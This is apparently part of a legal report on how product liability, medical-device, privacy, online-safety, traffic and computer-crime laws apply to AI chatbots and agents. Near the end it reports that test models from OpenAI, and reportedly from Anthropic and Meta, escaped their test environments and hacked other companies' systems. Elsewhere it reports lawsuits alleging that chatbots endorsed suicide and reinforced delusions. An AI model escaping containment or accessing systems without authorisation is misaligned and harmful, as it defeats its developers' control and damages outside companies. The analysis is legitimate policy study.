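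The line is easier to apply to some of these features than to others. A company can change how long a chatbot remembers things without editing any particular answer, but sycophancy exists only in what the chatbot writes. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. OpenAI can argue that these complaints are about ideas. The plaintiffs can answer that no author chose the words, and that a tendency appearing across thousands of conversations is a property of the software.

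OpenAI can also argue, as Character Technologies did, that it provides a service. Its users reach ChatGPT through an account and may never own a copy of anything. Conway discussed two earlier California rulings that differ on this question. In 2023, a state trial judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, a federal judge considered several social media platforms feature by feature and found the alleged defects comparable to those of physical goods. That approach would help the ChatGPT plaintiffs more.

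One of the twelve cases has a counterpart in federal court. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. OpenAI failed to stop the second suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Two courts could therefore rule on whether the same conversations came from a defective product, and they might disagree.

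### Europe's new definition

The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products left it uncertain whether software was a product. Under its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is any movable item, and the term "includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software".

Under the recitals of the European Union directive, which explain how to read its articles, software is a product whether a customer stores it on a device, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and the directive covers products that a business gives away. Under these rules, Character Technologies could not have avoided strict liability by calling its app a service.

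A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product may change as it continues to learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to behave unexpectedly remains liable for harm the product causes. Foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a European developer could not rely on disclaimers as OpenAI did against Walters.

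The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Suppose a company promises that its meal-planning chatbot will exclude any food a user is allergic to. A woman enters "peanuts", cooks a sauce the chatbot recommends and ends up in hospital because the recipe called for a paste made from peanuts. She must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results.

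The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Once she establishes a defect, the court must presume that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, as an allergic reaction would be here. If the technology is so complex that her case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

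Rules like these might have given Walters the evidence he lacked, but the directive itself would not have helped him, because it does not compensate people for damage to their reputation.

The new definition has limits:

- **Information.** The recitals exclude information, including the content of e-books and media files. A mushroom guide is still not a product in Europe.
- **Services.** Services as such are outside, but a digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component of that product.
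- **Free software.** The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

The exclusion of information could revive the dispute in *Garcia*. The meal-planning company might argue that a recipe is information. The woman has a good answer, which is that the software failed to apply a promised filter, much as a faulty compass fails to point north. Someone who asks a general chatbot for medical advice and gets a wrong answer has a harder case. The chatbot is software, but a court could decide that the harm came from the information and not from how the software ran. European courts have not yet interpreted the new wording.

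### When and where the directive applies

The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. A recent correction changed the date from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The old rules cover only products marketed before December 9, so under the original wording, neither set of rules would have covered a product released that day.

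A chatbot that reached the European market in 2023 would ordinarily stay under the 1985 rules, which are unclear about software. Its developer has probably replaced the underlying model several times since. If it replaces the model again after December 8, a claimant could argue that the result is a new product, and the developer could argue that it is an update to the old one.

An injured person can sue a company under the directive only after a member state has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so is December 9, 2026. At least five of the 27 states have adopted the necessary legislation. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia, and lists Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia as unfinished in late November.

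Germany's parliament had scheduled its vote on the product liability bill for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week announced that the bill had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the new rules in Germany on December 9. Claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait, though Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to cover the delay.

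The national laws will also differ somewhat. According to the law firm Covington (2025), most states that had published drafts by August keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not. That defence could matter for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumption for complex technology, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

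### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when a defective one causes harm. Claimants would no longer depend on how each state's judges interpret "product".

The bill and the European directive both expand the existing category of products. The directive adds all software, while the bill adds only AI systems, so a court applying the bill would first have to decide whether an app was AI. European courts can avoid that question. But the bill defines harm more broadly than the directive does. As introduced, it includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical and psychological harm.

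Congress cannot use a definition to remove constitutional protection for speech. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech, a developer could concede that its system is a product under the Act and still argue that the First Amendment bars courts from punishing it for an idea. The bill would therefore settle the argument about services more fully than the argument about ideas.

### Losses that remain outside

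The European directive allows only people, not companies, to claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. According to the recitals, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

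Sewell Setzer's death is the kind of damage the directive covers. The directive does not cover Wolf River Electric's lost contracts, which are a company's financial loss, or the damage to the Munich publishers' reputation. A person whom an AI hiring tool rejects because of her ethnicity could not claim under it either, unless the rejection also caused a harm it covers, such as a medically recognised illness. Covington notes that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition for psychological harm, so claiming for it may be easier there.

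The drafters deliberately left the excluded losses to other laws, such as those on defamation, data protection and discrimination, and the directive does not affect claims under those laws. Calling a chatbot a product gives the victim of such a loss no new claim, and she may still have to prove fault without the evidence rules that help claimants under the directive.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in early 2025. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that European lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules.

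## Medical devices and online services: rules that depend on declared purpose

In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what the company says it is for. Companies whose chatbots give identical answers can therefore have different legal duties. A company has far less influence over whether its software is a product under the new European directive, because it can't change that by calling the software something else.

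### Intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing disease, or in its "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention". A flat wooden stick is therefore a device if it is sold as a tongue depressor, but not if it is sold for making ice lollies. Unless a device carries little risk, its maker generally needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it.

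A maker cannot decide whether its product is legally a medical device just by printing a disclaimer. The FDA judges intent from external evidence, which can include the product's design, the circumstances of its sale and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it, according to *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion piece from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law. In practice the maker's own claims still matter most, because they are the easiest evidence to find and the hardest to explain away.

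### Wellness and clinical decision support

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 by exempting several categories of software (DLA Piper, *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances*, 2026). Two of these categories matter for chatbots.

The first is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, such as a step counter. The FDA also has a broader policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone, even if they might technically be devices. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises that companies must keep their claims and marketing away from specific diseases to benefit. Most mental health apps are offered as wellness products that the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised.

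The second exemption is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide what to do. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must also let professionals check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients does not qualify.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both subjects. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI, although neither guidance document mentions AI. Gonzalez and Newberger also found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. Under the 2022 guidance, decision support software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of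 a list of options did not qualify for the exemption. The FDA now accepts that software offering a single recommendation, even a diagnosis, is not necessarily a regulated device, according to *OpenAI invites you to upload medical records to ChatGPT* (Aguilar, 2026), published by the health news site STAT.

The FDA changed its wellness guidance too. In July 2025 it had sent WHOOP a warning letter for selling an unauthorised device, a wristband that estimated blood pressure. Six months later a similar product could generally be sold if it was low-risk, did not diagnose disease and did not claim to be "medical grade", according to Reason's *The FDA's Hands Off Approach to Medical AI* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the change. Congress had not changed the statute in between. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that guidance describes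 the agency's current thinking and binds nobody. But private parties cannot sue to enforce the Act, so the FDA's view usually decides what companies can sell.

### One answer about chest pain

A 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had pressure in her chest for twenty minutes and that her left arm aches. The chatbot replies that these symptoms suggest a heart attack and she should call an ambulance and chew an aspirin unless she is allergic to it.

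Suppose first that the chatbot is an app whose maker advertises that it can recognise a heart attack from a description of the symptoms. The advertisement shows that the maker intends it to diagnose a disease. The wellness exemption does not apply, since a heart attack is a specific disease and a wrong answer could kill her. The exemption for decision support does not apply either, because the app advises a patient. Even if the maker sold it only to doctors, that exemption might not apply, since the FDA assumes that a clinician in an emergency has no time to check the software's reasoning. The app is therefore a device, and the maker breaks the law by selling it without authorisation, even if every answer is right.

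Suppose the same words come from a general assistant. Its maker advertises it for writing, programming and answering questions, and tells users in its terms not to rely on it for medical advice. By late 2025, for example, OpenAI's usage policy barred people from using its products for advice that requires a professional licence, according to Law360. The maker has made no claim about any disease, so the assistant is probably not a device, in which case it needs no exemption. The result would be the same if the assistant had wrongly told her she had indigestion.

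The FDA could also try to prove intent by showing that the maker knew people asked the assistant about chest pain and let it answer. The agency does not appear to have tested that argument against a general-purpose chatbot.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced on January 7, 2026, falls between these two products. Users can upload their medical records, and OpenAI offers to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI also states on its website that the service "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had largely escaped the FDA until then, but that this product could bring OpenAI within the agency's reach.

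In the Petrie-Flom Center article, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is already a device. They reason that OpenAI knows people will use it to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor, and that its design choice not to block medical questions reveals its intent. This goes too far, since the same reasoning would make a search engine a medical device. The features OpenAI built are better evidence, because taking in a patient's records and explaining her test results is much closer to diagnosis than failing to refuse a question.

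Law360 reports that courts have not yet dealt with this question in any depth, so it is too early to call ChatGPT Health an example of a category gap. The definition may well cover the service, in which case the obstacle is that the FDA has not enforced it.

### Whether models keep to their declared purpose

A disclaimer would be more convincing if companies could make their models follow it. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). Weissman explained the study to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

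The researchers tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Their prompts imitated a clinician who describes a patient, asks for advice and then asks again as the patient's condition changes. They based their criteria on the FDA's decision-support guidance and gave the models one or several examples of answers that would not count as device output. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times and counted how many answers met the criteria.

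The instructions and examples did not reliably work. Both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of medical settings, most often in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling the emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which takes training.

The study shows that what a model writes can differ from what its maker intends, even when someone tries to make them match. It does not show that OpenAI or Meta sold unlicensed devices, because the legal test concerns the maker's intent and the study measured the models' output. The study also used the older guidance, so some single recommendations that counted as device-like in 2025 might not count now. Emergency advice probably still would, since time-critical use can still bring software under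 FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

A newer test, reported by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, concerned patients instead of clinicians. In July 2025, the researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3) 227 real questions that people had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms persisted or got worse. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent symptoms, but DeepSeek-V3 gave a clear referral less often (in 74% of answers, against 88% or 89% for the others).

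That result seems to conflict with O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* because the two measured different things. Reis and colleagues graded each answer by the strongest advice in it, so "see your GP" scored higher than "I am not a doctor", and an answer could get a high grade without any disclaimer. Frequent referrals make the models safer, but they do not clearly support a company's claim that its chatbot isn't for medical use, because deciding that one patient needs an ambulance and another can wait is a medical judgement.

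### The FDA's position in 2026

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI.

The paper addresses how the FDA could review medical devices that use generative AI. The agency normally reviews a device for a particular use, but a generative model can receive far more inputs and produce far more outputs than anyone could test. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" review, partly modelled on the exams and supervision that doctors go through. It might also accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. Companies that supply the underlying models could file confidential information about them for the FDA to use when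 it reviews devices built on those models.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It also concerns products that are already devices. Commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's oversight, as MedTech Dive reported in September, although the American Medical Association called for tighter regulation of them in April.

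The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the same outlet that most companies with generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". They build administrative software and other products that do not trigger the device rules, and wait for someone else to go first. Because the rules rely on declared purpose, they perversely burden a company that openly offers to recognise heart attacks and tests its app for that, but not a company with an untested general assistant.

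### The case for keeping the limit

A rule that instead treated any software able to give medical advice as a device would be far too broad, because it would cover every general chatbot. Most uses of these chatbots have nothing to do with medicine, and many of the medical questions people ask them are harmless. Weissman himself thinks a language model might be as good as Wikipedia at explaining what pneumonia is, but he thinks models cannot safely answer questions about how to treat a particular patient's pneumonia now.

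A developer facing device rules for its whole product might need FDA approval each time it changed the model. Making the chatbot refuse medical questions would be cheaper. The woman with chest pain would then get no answer, even though the best answer is a simple one that any bystander could give. Weissman points out that much of the emergency advice in his study was of this kind, and that models might usefully tell people to start CPR or give naloxone for an opioid overdose.

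The main argument on the other side is that chatbots give too many wrong medical answers. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a study in which chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy, which leaves many wrong answers when millions of people ask. This supports regulating the medical answers, but not everything else the software does.

Weissman suggests options between the extremes. Developers could find better ways to keep a model to its approved use, or the FDA could create a new type of authorisation for general decision support. The agency could also set different rules for clinicians and bystanders. He finds the general authorisation appealing but concedes that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

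### Health records

American health privacy law is similarly limited by who holds a record. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its privacy rules bind "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and most doctors and hospitals. They also bind "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for covered entities.

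Under HIPAA, a hospital needs a patient's permission to disclose her blood test result for most purposes unrelated to her care or payment for it. If she uploads the result to a consumer chatbot, that copy is just as sensitive, but HIPAA does not protect it because the chatbot company is not her doctor or insurer and does not work for one.

OpenAI now has products on both sides of this line. *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that the company launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026 and offers to sign the agreements that professionals need before they can use it with patient data. A blood test result sent to OpenAI could thus have HIPAA's protection if a doctor entered it but not if the patient did.

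The patient's copy has some legal protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states, including Washington, have laws on consumer health data. The gap predates chatbots, since fitness and period-tracking apps have long held health information outside HIPAA. Chatbots widen it by giving people a reason to share their whole medical history.

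### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is a clearer example of a gap in legal definitions, because the regulator said that the Act's definitions had stopped it from acting. The Act requires online services to protect people from illegal content, but it mainly covers "user-to-user" services, where people share content with each other, and "search" services, which search more than one website or database. It also requires services that publish pornography to check users' ages.

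Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that a chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. These conditions depend on how the service works rather than on its declared purpose. But the provider chooses the features, and adding a sharing function or live web search can change its legal duties even if the underlying model stays the same.

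Within weeks, this gap limited what Ofcom could investigate. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Grok had an account on the social network X and was also available as a separate service. Ofcom could investigate X, which is plainly a user-to-user service, and opened an investigation on January 12. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok, only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

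The people who made or shared such images could still be committing crimes. The offence of sharing intimate images, which Parliament rewrote in 2023, already covered AI fakes, and creating such a fake became an offence on February 6. But the Act did not require the standalone service to prevent illegal images.

Parliament responded fairly quickly. The government proposed a new section 216A of the Act, which lets ministers use regulations to extend the Act to generative AI services it does not yet cover, and this power became law on April 29 as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) attributes the gap in coverage to "certain technicalities of the way that the service operates". The power applies to "AI services", meaning internet services capable of producing AI-generated content, whether or not they let users share content or search.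 But the 2026 Act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains, because ministers must still write the regulations.

In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Baroness Kidron complained that the power did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content, which leaves out much that can harm a child. By contrast, Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he considered already too prescriptive.

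On December 8, 2026, ministers opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that they are asking how to close the gap, not whether to. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the UK government promises regulations in 2027, at least a year after Ofcom announced that it could not investigate Grok's standalone service.

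## Laws that assume a human wrongdoer

Britain's online safety rules apply to the companies that run services. Traffic codes, licensing laws and computer crime statutes mostly apply to whoever drives, treats patients or breaks into a computer, and their drafters assumed that would be a human. Some of these laws require only that a person did the act. Others also require that the person intended it, which is hard to prove when software does something nobody at the company wanted.

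### Traffic tickets

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They pulled it over and found nobody inside. According to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025), they issued no citation because there was no driver to cite.

California's rules on turning, speeding and signalling apply mostly to the "driver" of a vehicle, and a ticket for breaking one goes on that person's licence. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the Los Angeles Times that citations "must be issued to a licensed person" (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). San Francisco's *Police Directive AV* (2023) had already told officers that they could cite a safety driver, if there was one, and the registered owner for mechanical or registration faults, but nobody for a moving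 violation by a car in driverless mode.

Parking rules can be enforced without a human driver because the ticket goes to the vehicle's owner. Waymo's cars received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

The Waymo U-turn is one of the better examples of a category gap, though no court appears to have confirmed it. California already defined the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The current statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), keeps that wording. The Vehicle Code also counts companies as persons, so a prosecutor could have argued that Waymo was the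 operator and therefore answerable as the driver. The evidence for the gap is how police and the DMV read the law, which is weaker than a judge's ruling. Arizona and Texas removed the doubt by changing their laws to let police cite robotaxis, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*.

### What AB 1777 changed

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" under AB 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought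 the car had put people at risk.

The DMV's April announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026), says this allows police to cite companies for moving violations. But a notice carries no fine or licence points. A background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), adds that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends largely on companies to report themselves. The Teamsters union complained that human drivers would still face fines while companies would only receive notices. AB 1777 identified someone to hold responsible for the U-turn but set no penalty.

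The more serious sanction is losing the permit that a company needs to run driverless cars. Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit, and according to the California State Assembly it had acted against just two companies. One was Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023 after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. The April rules let the DMV impose narrower limits, such as on where or when a fleet may operate.

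The DMV used that kind of restriction on November 11, when it barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV did not have to identify a driver or show that anyone had meant to enter the closure. Losing the freeways probably costs Waymo far more than U-turn tickets would.

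Another law, SB 1246, will let local authorities fine a company up to $10,000, starting in 2028, when its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### Britain's authorised company

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* establishes in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Every vehicle the government authorises must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that bears this responsibility. A vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains.

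The Act calls a person in the vehicle the "user-in-charge" if its self-driving feature is on and she could take control but hasn't. Suppose she is reading a novel on the motorway when the car breaks the speed limit. She commits no offence if she can prove she was the user-in-charge at the time. Her immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she is still reading when the time allowed runs out. If she is drunk, she can be guilty even if the car drives perfectly, because the Act otherwise treats her as the driver and her immunity does not cover her own condition.

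If a vehicle commits any traffic infraction, the regulator acts against the company. It can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, and it can also impose fines. People can still be criminally liable for some decisions. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* gives the example of supplying false safety information that leads to a death or serious injury. A court can ask what a person knew when she supplied that information, but it cannot usefully ask the same about an automated car that speeds.

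Parliament also expected to miss some references to drivers in older laws, so the Act lets ministers change or clarify how those laws apply to a user-in-charge without a new statute each time.

These rules have not yet been applied to a speeding car. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the Act is expected to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027, although its part on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026.

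### Chatbots that claim a licence

Every American state makes it an offence to practise medicine without a licence, and many also restrict who may use titles such as "doctor" or "psychologist". California's statute applies to "any person" who practises, or who "holds himself or herself out as practicing". Some chatbot characters describe themselves as therapists and may invent qualifications if asked. A chatbot is not a person, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so the company can argue that it never claimed to be a doctor.

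State officials have pursued companies anyway. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio for presenting chatbots as mental health tools. He relied on consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business practices whether or not anyone has practised medicine.

Pennsylvania took the more direct route in May 2026 by suing Character Technologies under the state's medical licensing law. It alleges that one of the company's characters told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. The suit tests whether the word "person" leaves a gap in the law at all. A court could find that a company practises medicine, or claims to, through software it runs, much as it could through an employee. The court could also accept that no reasonable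 user would believe a fictional character. The company would then win because nobody was deceived, regardless of what "person" means.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing bans on misleading health titles to any person or entity that "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or output. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and the boards that license doctors and other professionals can enforce the law.

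AB 489 extends the existing list of titles to a new party. This keeps the law simple, but it covers only what a chatbot calls itself. A chatbot named "Sunny" that never mentions a qualification could provide something very like psychotherapy for a year without violating it. In 2025, Illinois regulated the treatment itself. No individual, corporation or entity may offer therapy there, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois rule applies to Sunny if its conversations count as therapy, which is harder to decide the more the company describes it as a friend or a wellness coach.

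### Agents that entered other companies' systems

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

If an employee of one of these companies had deliberately done the same thing, the main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would plainly apply. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to make clear that it did not want to punish people who enter a system by mistake or through carelessness. Some of the Act's provisions on damage require only recklessness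 about the damage, but the access itself must still be intentional.

The best-known precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had planned and crashed computers across the early internet. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had that intent because he wrote his program to get into other people's machines. According to the public accounts, a laboratory that puts an agent in what it believes is a closed environment has not intended to access anyone else's computers.

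The word "whoever" in the Act can include a company, so the obstacle is intent. The case therefore belongs with those in which another element fails. AI still matters because there may be no employee whose state of mind counts as the company's, as in the claims against OpenAI and Google over invented accusations.

That defence gets weaker with repetition. A company that knows its agents break out under certain conditions, and repeats the test under those conditions, is much closer to intending the result. But recklessness about access is not enough, so a jury would have to find more than that the company knowingly took a bad risk.

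Victims face the same limit if they sue under the Act, which also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. They can still sue for ordinary negligence under state law, where they would not have to prove that anyone meant to break in. A hacked company would argue that a developer testing models with strong hacking skills owed outsiders reasonable care in containing those models. It might struggle to recover its costs, since courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss.

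California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, did not apply either. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would depend on what the model did, so nobody would need to prove what its developer intended.

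### The research exemption in Europe

The European Union's AI Act may not cover models that are still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another provision exempts research and testing before release more generally. Some lawyers argue that these exclusions put the intrusions outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

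The exemption for testing does not extend to tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape in which a system breaks into a real company's servers fits that definition poorly, though it may sound like a real-world test.

The European Commission applies its rules earlier in a model's life than the lawyers' argument suggests. Its 2025 guidelines treat the life cycle as beginning with the main training run, and the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks that arise from "development" as well as from use. On this view, once a company releases a model in Europe, its duties can cover what happened during testing. The argument for an exemption is stronger for models that companies never release, which is a problem if those are the most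 dangerous ones.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. That would suggest the Commission does not accept the exemption as a complete answer, but the EU's courts would make the final decision.

### The defence that the AI did it

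In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. When Moffatt sought the money from a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

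A California statute, AB 316, has banned a version of this defence since January 2026. It covers civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. A hacked company suing an AI developer in California would no longer have to answer the claim that the agent alone was to blame, but it would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. Mark Walters, the radio host, would have lost to OpenAI even if the Act had applied, because he had no evidence of carelessness and no damages. The Act's main use may be to save claimants the cost of arguing over whether the agent alone was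 to blame.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the rules on acting through others, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. Under this rule, a company cannot blame its software as if the software were an independent contractor.

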